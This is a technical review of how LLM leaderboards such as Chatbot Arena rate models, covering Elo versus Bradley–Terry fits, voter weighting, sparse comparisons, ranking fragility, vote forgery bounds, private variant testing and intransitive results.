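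Boubdir and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 64. Under a single ordering, high values made close contests much less stable. When they averaged over 100 orderings, high values became useful because the ratings separated faster. They recommend a small K for closely matched models and a larger one where there is a clear winner. This advice is hard to apply to a leaderboard, which usually contains both kinds of pair. The analyst would also have to know which models are close before choosing K, although the ratings are supposed to provide that information.

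In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2024) proved that the average rating error is at most a constant times √K when K is small, for players of fixed strength who meet at random and whose results follow the rating curve. If the error shrinks at that rate, halving it means dividing K by four, and new models then take four times as long to reach their level.

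They also point out that Elo ratings are typically biased, so even the long-run average differs from the true strength. This happens because a favourite's predicted score rises more slowly as its lead grows, so a 50-point drop in its lead lowers the prediction by more than a 50-point rise increases it. The updates balance only when the average prediction matches the actual score, which requires the average lead to be slightly too large. For two models with a 75–25 record, by a rough calculation, the excess is 8 points for a K of 32 and 1 point for a K of 4. Averaging thousands of shuffles therefore gives a stable result that still differs slightly from that of a single fit.

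Elo approaches the single Bradley–Terry fit if K, the step size, shrinks as battles accumulate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if K shrinks at a suitable rate, Elo's average log loss over T battles among N models exceeds that of the best Bradley–Terry ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T). This holds even if the results don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

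The same researchers tested several rating systems on 1.49 million Arena battles among 129 models, predicting each result from the battles before it. Elo had an average log loss of 0.6607, Glicko 0.6602 and TrueSkill 0.6611. The choice of system hardly matters for forecasting votes, but log loss is poor at detecting errors that reorder a leaderboard. If two models are equally good and a system wrongly puts them 20 points apart, its expected log loss rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6948, yet 20 points is most of the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

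### Four methods compared

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko with a method based on a Markov chain, in which imaginary walkers move at random between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's battles at random and goes to the winner with probability 0.8 or the loser with probability 0.2. A model's score is the share of walkers on it in the long run.

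The human votes came from two datasets. The Arena set had 244,978 battles among 57 models, and some models had fewer than 1,000 battles while others had more than 30,000. The set from a tool called SLAM had 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 battles for each model.

They judged the methods by three criteria. The first was how often a ranking kept models A, B and C in that order when A had won most of its battles against B, and B most of its battles against C. The second was how well a method predicted a held-out quarter of the votes. The third was how sensitive a method was to its settings, which they tested by running each adjustable method with 100 different values.

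| Method | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction (F1), Arena | Prediction (F1), SLAM | Sensitivity to settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 | High |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 | Low |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 | Low on SLAM, higher on Arena |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 | No settings to vary |

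Bradley–Terry kept the most triples in order on both sets, though its lead on SLAM was small. It kept 68 of the 120 triples there, and Elo kept 63. On SLAM's evenly spread battles, the methods predicted about equally well, and each gave nearly the same order as a simple table of win rates. They disagreed more on Arena's uneven battles, where the rank correlation between Glicko and Bradley–Terry was 0.81, compared with 0.99 on SLAM.

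The F1 scores are based on win totals instead of single battles, which is why they look high even though the contests are often close to a coin toss. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the number of wins a method predicted with the number that occurred. A method that predicted 60 wins when there were 50 would score about 0.91.

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for the rest. They advise against Elo, although it had the best prediction score on Arena, because that score depended so much on K. They argue that a new model may win most of its first few battles, and Bradley–Terry will then rank it too high, whereas Glicko's rating deviation allows for the uncertainty of a short record. They also found that Bradley–Terry predicted GPT-4 Turbo's results poorly, with an F1 of 0.82 compared with Glicko's 0.96. They think the model's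 lopsided record of 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses led the regression to overestimate its strength.

The explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's low score is doubtful. Nearly 4,000 losses is plenty of data, and a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins on the votes it uses, so it should predict the total fairly accurately on a random quarter of the same collection. The low score may instead reflect how GPT-4 Turbo's wins were spread across its opponents, or a detail such as how ties were treated.

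The concern about new models is sounder, but Glicko isn't the only way to address it. Glicko starts each model at 1500, which keeps a new model's rating close to that value while it has few battles. A Bradley–Terry fit that penalises large strengths has much the same effect. Glicko ratings also depend partly on the order of votes. Shuffling votes within a rating period doesn't change the ratings, but moving votes between periods does, and the analyst chooses how long a period lasts.

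*Ranking Unraveled* also disputes the advice to average over 100 or more orderings. The researchers ran Elo twice on the SLAM votes, with a K of 25 and 10,000 shuffles each time. Llama 2 7B Chat and StableLM Zephyr 3B swapped places between runs, and the higher-ranked of the two led by more than 10 points each time. The researchers conclude that shuffling can't make Elo stable.

That result seems inconsistent with the arithmetic of averaging. A single ordering with a K of 25 leaves a random error of about 47 points in a model's rating, so the average of 10,000 independent orderings should have an error of about half a point, far too small to produce such a swing. Perhaps the two runs did not average the ratings the way Boubdir and colleagues recommend. Judging by both papers, averaging does reduce order effects, but it takes thousands of Elo runs to approximate the result of a single fit.

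### Estimating each voter's ability

*am-ELO* (2025) argues that testing language models is a static process, so any error caused by the order of the votes comes from the algorithm rather than the data. Its first change is to replace the running updates with a maximum-likelihood fit, as Bradley–Terry does. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per vote, so shuffling the votes doesn't change it. It is also concave in the ratings, so the same votes give a single best set of ratings in any order, apart from the choice of zero point, as long as every way of dividing the models into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other.

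The second change gives each voter k an ability, θ_k, which multiplies the rating gap:

P(voter k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k(R_i − R_j)))

The ratings here are on the natural-log scale, and an ability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a voter with an ability of 1 prefers the better of two models 64% of the time. A voter with an ability of 2 would prefer it 76% of the time, one with an ability of 0 would choose at random, and one with an ability of −1 would prefer the worse model 64% of the time. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes an extension of Bradley–Terry with the same formula as *am-ELO*, and a version that uses a normal curve.

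The fit has no answer key, so it can judge voters only by how well they agree with the ratings. Let W be 1 if the voter chose model i and 0 otherwise, and let P be the predicted chance of that choice. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives one condition for each voter and one for each model:

Σ (R_i − R_j)(W − P) = 0, over all of voter k's votes

Σ θ_k(W − P) = 0, over all of model i's battles

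Under the first condition, a voter who usually sides with the higher-rated model gets a high ability, and votes on pairs with a wide rating gap count most toward that ability. Under the second, each vote affects the ratings in proportion to the voter's ability, so a voter with an ability of 0.2 has a fifth of the weight of a voter with an ability of 1. The ratings and abilities depend on each other, so the software has to estimate them together.

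The votes alone determine neither the scale of the ratings nor the direction of the ranking. Doubling every rating gap and halving every voter's ability would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would flipping the sign of both, which would reverse the ranking and imply that most voters tend to prefer the worse model. *am-ELO* normalises the abilities so that they sum to a fixed positive number, which sets the scale and rules out the reversed ranking. In effect, this assumes that voters are on balance better than chance at recognising the better model.

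Weighting voters can help when their quality varies a lot. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a test with six lower-quality judges and two higher-quality ones. Scores weighted by judge quality came closer to a reference ranking than unweighted scores did, especially in the order of the models. However, the reference came from applying the same weighted method to the full data. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce its full-data result from a smaller, noisier set of votes, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent standard.

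Ability estimates also need many votes from each person. If someone has cast only three votes, all for the higher-rated model, the best-fitting estimate of their ability is infinite. Researchers outside a leaderboard company may be unable to group votes by person. For example, the Arena votes analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, although one person may have cast several.

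A low ability may mean only that a voter disagrees with the majority. Someone who runs the code before voting might often reject the polished answer that everyone else prefers, and fitting the model would then reduce that person's influence. Adding abilities also weakens the guarantee of a single best set of ratings and abilities, because the log-likelihood is no longer concave once it contains the product of an ability and a rating gap. It may have several peaks, and the software's starting values could affect which one it finds.

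### What remains under a single fit

The order of the votes and the choice of K cause instability only because Elo updates the ratings one battle at a time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit removes both problems. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, chose Bradley–Terry for this reason. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) still uses running Elo, but adds a Bradley–Terry fit because the Elo scores depend on the order of the match-ups.

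A single fit does not remove the effect of chance on which votes people cast. Arena now reports this uncertainty as a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place a model could hold, given every model's confidence interval. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. On the rounded scores of 30 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's spread runs from first to fourth, because the intervals of the next three models all reach above the bottom of Carbon's. The spread may still understate how easily the order can change, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top places.

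The ranking also depends on which votes the analyst decides to count. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it also started adding such votes from the previous two months, and warned that scores might shift slightly. These battles had longer and harder prompts on average, with more coding, and none of them counted as ties. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the 1st. Anyone who fits the same statistical model to the same battles will get the same ratings, but only if they also use the same cut-off date.

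## Sparse and uneven comparisons

Arena's text leaderboard lists 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs. If the site had spread its 9.24 million votes evenly, each pair would have about 100 votes. But Arena compares a new model only with models it still offers, so a chatbot that left the site in 2023 has never been compared with one added in 2026. Among the 129 models that Ameli and colleagues analysed, 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, or 42%, had been compared.

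If two models have never been paired in a battle, the gap between their ratings has to be estimated from their battles with other models. The comparison graph has a point for each model and a link between any two that have been paired. A Bradley–Terry fit combines all the chains of links between two models and gives more weight to chains with more battles. If preferences form cycles, different chains imply different gaps, and the ranking also depends on which models were paired.

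### Missing and thin links

Suppose models A and B have been compared only with each other, and so have C and D. Adding 500 points to the ratings of both C and D changes none of the predictions for battles that took place, so the votes can't show which pair is stronger. A fit that penalises large strengths still produces ratings, but it gives both pairs the same average, however different their quality.

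*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, simulated this problem with seven models of known strength and 2,000 battles. When all the models could meet, the fitted order matched the true one. When only some pairs could, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. The paper argues that removing models from the site could split its comparison graph in this way, but does not show that it has. A complete split seems unlikely because new models keep meeting some that arrived before them. Arena also still counts retired models' battles, so those models continue to connect others.

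A more realistic problem is that very few battles connect two groups of models. Suppose two large groups are joined by a single pair that has met 25 times, with 13 wins and 12 losses. The estimated ratings of these two models differ by 14 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 136 points. Every comparison between the groups has at least that margin, even if each group has a million battles of its own. Changing one of the 25 votes would shift one whole group by 28 points relative to the other.

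### Votes needed for a given margin

These margins follow from how much information a battle provides. If A has a chance p of beating B, one battle adds p(1 − p) to the information about the gap between them, measured in log-odds. For near-equal models, this is about 1/4. The standard error after n battles is therefore 1/√(n/4), or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts it to rating points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin:

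margin ≈ 680/√n points

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many battles. Battles between unevenly matched models provide less information, so a pair 400 points apart needs about three times as many battles as an equal pair to reach the same margin of error.

If two models have each battled a third model but never each other, the errors from both pairings add to the error in the estimated gap between them. Matching the precision of a direct comparison then takes twice as many battles per pairing, or four times as many in total. A chain of three pairings takes nine times as many in total.

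| 95% margin on the gap | Battles if the models meet directly | Total battles through one intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1,160 | 4,600 |
| 10 points | 4,600 | 18,500 |
| 5 points | 18,500 | 74,000 |
| 2 points | 116,000 | 464,000 |

A real comparison graph has many chains between most pairs of models, and each one reduces the error. The variance of the gap between two models equals the resistance between two points in an electrical circuit where each link is a wire with a conductance of n × p(1 − p). Adding wires in parallel lowers the resistance, but it stays high if the only route between the points includes a wire with low conductance.

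For a model that meets many well-measured opponents, the margin on its own rating is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the model's number of votes. This formula gives 10.4 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has 4,255 votes, and Arena's published margin is 10. For Gemini 4 Argon, which has 28,856 votes, it gives 4.0, compared with a published 5.

Arena could get more from each vote by choosing informative pairs. Chiang and colleagues proposed picking a pair with a probability proportional to how much one more battle would reduce the standard error of its win rate:

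√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1))

Here σ² is the variance of a single result. For the same σ², a pair with 100 battles is about 1,000 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site used this rule. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of October 2026, each public model is typically equally likely to be picked, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April version gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of these adjustments, but the October version gives no examples.

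### Reweighting, minimum votes and rank spread

In July 2025, Arena began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often each pair of models appears. This helps when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about some pairs. Suppose A does unusually well against B, and the two meet far more often than other pairs. Without weights, A's rating would mostly reflect that one match-up. If Bradley–Terry described every pair exactly, uneven sampling would not bias the ratings, and reweighting would only add noise.

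Giving each opponent equal weight increases random error when the number of battles is uneven. Suppose a model has fought 10,000 battles against one opponent and 100 against another. The average of its two win rates is then about as uncertain as it would be with 396 battles split evenly between the two opponents. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties after the change.

Reweighting can make the recorded battles approximate a more even schedule, but it cannot supply results for pairs of models that were never compared, or show how a retired model would answer this year's prompts. Arena's claim in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased, no matter how the site sets the sampling probabilities, is therefore too strong.

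The minimum of 1,000 votes keeps very uncertain ratings off the list. A model with 50 votes would have a margin of error of about 96 points, which falls to about 22 with 1,000 votes. That is still most of the 26-point gap between first and tenth place. The minimum also doesn't guarantee a suitable mix of opponents or voters.

Rank spread, the range of places a model could hold, shows how much of the ranking the votes leave uncertain. In the scores of 30 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth, but its spread ran from third to at least tenth. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

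This rule is cautious for a single pair. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points, with a margin of error of only about 12 if the errors are independent, yet their intervals overlap slightly. The rule isn't cautious enough for the whole list, because if each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rating, about 21 of the 427 will miss it. Rank spread also covers only chance variation in the votes, so a badly biased rating can still have a narrow spread.

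### How few votes hold up a rank

A close ranking can depend on a handful of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of removing each battle on the gap between models i and j:

change in (u_i − u_j) ≈ −(s − p) × (e_i − e_j)ᵀ H⁻¹ x

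The first factor is the surprise, where s is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is its predicted chance of winning. The second factor measures how much the battle affects the gap. The vector x has +1 and −1 in the entries for the two models that fought, e_i − e_j does the same for the target pair, and H measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the ratings change. The method removes the battles with the largest estimated effects and then refits the ratings exactly, so every reversal it reports is real, although removing fewer battles might have been enough.

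Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker model is unexpected, so removing it raises a rating nearly twice as much as removing a loss to an equally rated model. GPT-4-1106-preview had played more battles than any other model, so a lack of battles does not explain the result.

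*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding votes and flipping their results. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top competitor in each study. It includes basketball and tennis for comparison.

| Dataset | Results | Removals, 2025 study | Removals, 2026 study | Flips, 2026 study |
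|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | – | – |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | – | – |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

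The two studies sometimes found very different numbers of removals for the same data, perhaps because they handled ties differently or used different search methods. The counts are best treated as upper limits.

MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions, had the most robust ranking of the AI datasets. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* suggests its expert judges and discriminating questions as likely reasons. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make its ranking robust. Close competitors can make a ranking fragile even when every result is correct. In the basketball data, where the winners are not in dispute, removing 17 of nearly 110,000 results changed the leader.

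This fragility is less surprising than the percentage of votes removed can make it seem, because a rating depends mainly on the model's own battles, which may be a tiny part of the total. With 4,255 votes, Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about 0.16 points for each win against an equal opponent that became a loss. About 43 such changes, or 1% of Carbon's votes and 0.0005% of all votes on the leaderboard, would erase its 7-point lead over Argon.

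The votes in these experiments were also hand-picked. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Even after 30 carefully chosen flips, the new order had a rank correlation of about 0.985 with the original. In a stricter test, the lower model had to overtake its neighbour by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took 13 times as many changes on average. At one boundary in the Arena data, swapping the models took two removals, but passing the stricter test took 19.

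Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Deleting the most influential of the 64 models in the Arena data, along with its battles (6.2% of the total), changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was, as one would expect if many chains run through it.

### Tolerance for forged votes

A confidence interval assumes that the votes are genuine. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many votes someone would have to forge before a claim that A beats B lost its guarantee. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every battle against B:

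K = Π (1 + λ(W − ½))

Here K is the gambler's money after all the battles, λ is the size of the bet, and W is 1 for a win by A, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. If A has no advantage, the chance that K ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A large K is therefore evidence for A, and one forged win can multiply it by at most 1 + λ/2. The number of forged votes that the claim can withstand is

B = ln(K/20) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down

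Suppose A has 600 wins and 400 losses, and λ is 0.2. The logarithm of K is 15.0, so the claim can withstand 126 forged votes. It can withstand only 60 flips of existing losses, because each flip removes a loss as well as adding a win and so has about twice the effect. With 510 wins and 490 losses, the gambler loses money and the claim gets no guarantee. The published method uses 14 bet sizes together because smaller bets suit closer contests.

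Khosravi and Huo applied it to 1.8 million Arena votes among 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They plotted four pairs of models. The rankings of the well-separated pairs withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many flipped ones, while the ranking of the closest pair withstood about 200. When the guarantee had to cover every pair on the leaderboard at once, the votes were not sufficient to certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

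In another test, an attacker promoted the slightly worse of two models. With 100 forged votes, an ordinary confidence interval wrongly certified the worse model as better 40% of the time, and with 400 it always did. The new method's error rate stayed at about 1%. The version designed for forged votes failed completely when the attacker flipped votes instead, so leaderboard operators have to choose the version whose guarantee covers the kind of attack they expect.

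The guarantee uses only direct battles between the two models. This makes it hard to manipulate through battles with a third model, but it also means the guarantee doesn't cover pairs with no direct battles. On a sparse leaderboard, that excludes many of the comparisons readers might want to make.

### Private testing

More votes reduce random error, but not bias. If the process that produces the votes favours one model, that model's rating settles on a value that is too high, while the margin of error shrinks.

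Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's rules introduced several biases. They combined data from January 2024 to April 2025 on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 companies and institutions. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

The best-known finding in "The Leaderboard Illusion" concerns private testing, in which a company enters an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so some attributions may be wrong. A company could test many variants and release the one with the highest score, while the other scores stayed private.

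Picking the highest of several scores favours variants that got lucky. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest rating will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Ties reduce this somewhat. Arena's published reply gives a similar figure of about 11 points for the same number of tests and votes. With Khosravi and Huo's method and a λ of 0.2, choosing the best of 27 variants uses up as much evidence as 35 forged votes.

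*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures. Its summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these numbers come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. The objection is sound, because that spread largely determines the gain.

The researchers also ran two tests on the real site. In the first, they submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two labels, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. The 17-point gap is well within its margin of about 30 points, so chance easily explains it. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting chance differences. In the second test, two different versions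 of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of about 34, so some of it may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

A gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes will reduce the error in the pooled rating to about 1 point. The gain lasts if the company chose a variant that voters really prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It is a benefit to readers who care about voters' preferences, but the company may have passed over a variant that is more useful elsewhere.

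### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, to improve users' experience.

Appearing more often narrows the margin of error on a model's rating and gives its maker more prompts to learn from, but does not in itself raise the rating. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena disputed an 8.8% figure for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open, since the study's open-weight and fully open-source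 groups add up to 38.6%.

To see whether Arena data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the one with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, these two versions scored 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively. Arena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. Still, the experiment suggests that training on Arena data can improve a model's results on Arena prompts without making it more capable in general.

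Retirement causes another kind of bias. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 87.8% of open-weight ones. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian would not gain from this change.

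A simulation shows how this can affect the whole list. Four models are compared in 2,000 battles, mostly on one kind of task at first and mostly on another later. Model B has a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through produced a completely different final order from keeping all four models. The win chances were invented, so the size of the effect on Arena is unknown. More votes on the remaining models would not remove the bias, because only new battles with D can show how it performs on the second task.

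### Arena's reply and present policy

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, and that large companies had more private tests because they developed more models.

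Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this response because it did not address how companies can choose among dozens of variants. He argued that the policy encourages companies to game the leaderboard, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well those companies are doing.

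Arena has since changed some of its practices. It promised to mark which models it had retired, and its policy now provides for a public list of them. In September 2025, according to its changelog, it added a "preliminary" tag for models it had first tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model has received enough votes after its release. This corrects for luck if the required number of votes is large. Arena had proposed 2,000 fresh votes in its reply, but the policy gives no figure.

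The policy still allows companies to test multiple variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and requires only 20% of battles to be between two public models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three variants at a time. Without those changes, readers can't tell whether a score belongs to a company's only variant or to the best of thirty.

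### Arena's commercial position

Arena began as a university research project but now sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025, it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. By June 2026, the service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes Arena's announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that the company is beginning to take on that role.

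The income gives Arena a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that the company has favoured any customer. Arena decides how often models appear, when to retire them and how many private variants a company may test, and its customers benefit from generous rules. But Arena also has a strong reason to protect its credibility, since few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted. Outsiders cannot check the effect of private testing, even with Arena's public code, because Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, according to Singh and colleagues.

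## Non-transitive comparisons

Transitivity means that if model A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. A leaderboard relies on this whenever it ranks two models that have not been compared directly. If C tends to beat A instead, the three models form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and any ranking of them contradicts at least one of the results.

### Degrees of transitivity

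Let p_AB be the chance that A beats B, and suppose that p_AB and p_BC are both at least 50%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A is at least even with C:

p_AC ≥ 50%

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to do at least as well against C as the larger of the other two chances:

p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC)

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than either, because it makes odds multiply along the chain and so fixes p_AC exactly:

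p_AC/(1 − p_AC) = p_AB/(1 − p_AB) × p_BC/(1 − p_BC)

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the weak condition allows any p_AC of at least 50%, the strong condition allows any p_AC of at least 70%, and Bradley–Terry allows only p_AC = 84.5%.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that an overall ordering can agree with every pair's result if and only if weak transitivity holds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for reward models. If no pair is tied, a single score can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if those choices form no cycle.

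Results can satisfy the strong condition and still not fit Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of battles, the fit puts 100 points between adjacent models and predicts win rates of 64%, 64% and 76%. The order is right, but each predicted win rate is about six percentage points off. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue that real-world games are typically "transitive, not additive" in this way.

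If only the weak condition holds, even the order can be wrong. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 55%, with the same number of battles between each pair. A wins both of its match-ups, but B wins 69.5% of its battles overall and A only 53%, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

### A worked cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If each pair meets in 1,000 battles, each model wins 700 against one opponent and 300 against the other. A Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total wins, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for predictions that use the true probabilities.

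Now suppose that A and C fight only 100 battles, and the other two pairs still fight 1,000 each. A has 730 wins, B has 1,000 and C has 370. The record is symmetrical around B, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If that gap is x in log-odds, A's predicted wins must satisfy

1000/(1 + e^(−x)) + 100/(1 + e^(−2x)) = 730

The solution is x = 0.628, or 109 points. The fit therefore predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. The 100 battles between A and C are enough to show that C usually wins, but the other 2,000 battles outweigh them in the fit.

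Making a different pair scarce puts a different model on top:

| Pair with only 100 battles | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–A | +109 | 0 | −109 |
| A–B | −109 | +109 | 0 |
| B–C | 0 | −109 | +109 |

In each row, the top-ranked model is the one that was rarely compared with the opponent that beats it. If A and C had never been compared, the fit would put A 294 points ahead of C and predict an 84.5% chance that A would win.

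Testing the ratings on held-out votes can miss this error. On new votes with the same mix of pairs, the ratings in the first row have a log loss of 0.641, better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, because most of the votes are on the two pairs they predict well. If the test used equal numbers of votes on each pair, the log loss would be 0.787, worse than a coin toss.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that without transitivity, estimated Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. They also proved that exactly one set of ratings still makes the expected Elo change zero, and that this set is the maximum-likelihood estimate. So even when there is a cycle, the ratings for a given mix of pairs settle on definite values that look like any others.

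A rating can have a very narrow margin of error even when the forecast for a particular pair of models is badly off. LMSYS chose a method for its confidence intervals that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but these intervals cover the best-fitting rating for a certain mix of pairs, not the forecast for each pair.

Arena's reweighting of battles would make the three ratings equal again, as long as every pair has met.

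### Cycles from small samples

Chance or inconsistent judges can produce cycles in a table of results. So can pooling results from voters or prompts that each yield a consistent but different ranking of the models.

Chance easily produces cycles when models are close in strength. If three models are equally good, either model in each pair is equally likely to be recorded as the winner. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles, so 25% of such trios will show one. If neighbouring models are 10 points apart and each pair has 500 battles, about 12% of trios will show a cycle. With 5,000 battles per pair, the share falls below 0.1%.

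LMSYS's 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena gives the win rates among 12 models, which form 220 trios. On the rounded figures, only two of these trios are cycles. In one, Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro 58% of the time, Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 54% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. In the other, Mixtral takes Gemini Pro's place, and the rates are 52%, 51% and 51%. Both cycles depend on GPT-3.5 Turbo's narrow lead over Claude 2.1 in 351 battles, where the margin of error is about five percentage points. If about four of those battles had gone the other way, there would be no cycles.

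*Elo Uncovered* names transitivity as one of two properties that a rating method should have, and concludes that Elo does not guarantee it. Boubdir and colleagues simulated battles between A and B and between B and C, with A stronger than B and B stronger than C, and checked whether the ratings came out in that order. With a K of 1 and 100 shuffles, the order was wrong in two of the four scenarios. In one of them, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, but C was rated above B, at 1361 to 1343. With a K of 16 and the same number of shuffles, the order was right in all four.

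The simulated models had a consistent order, so Elo caused the failures. B's rating fell because it lost heavily to A, and with such a small K, C's rating had not yet adjusted to that fall. A Bradley–Terry fit would have matched both win rates exactly.

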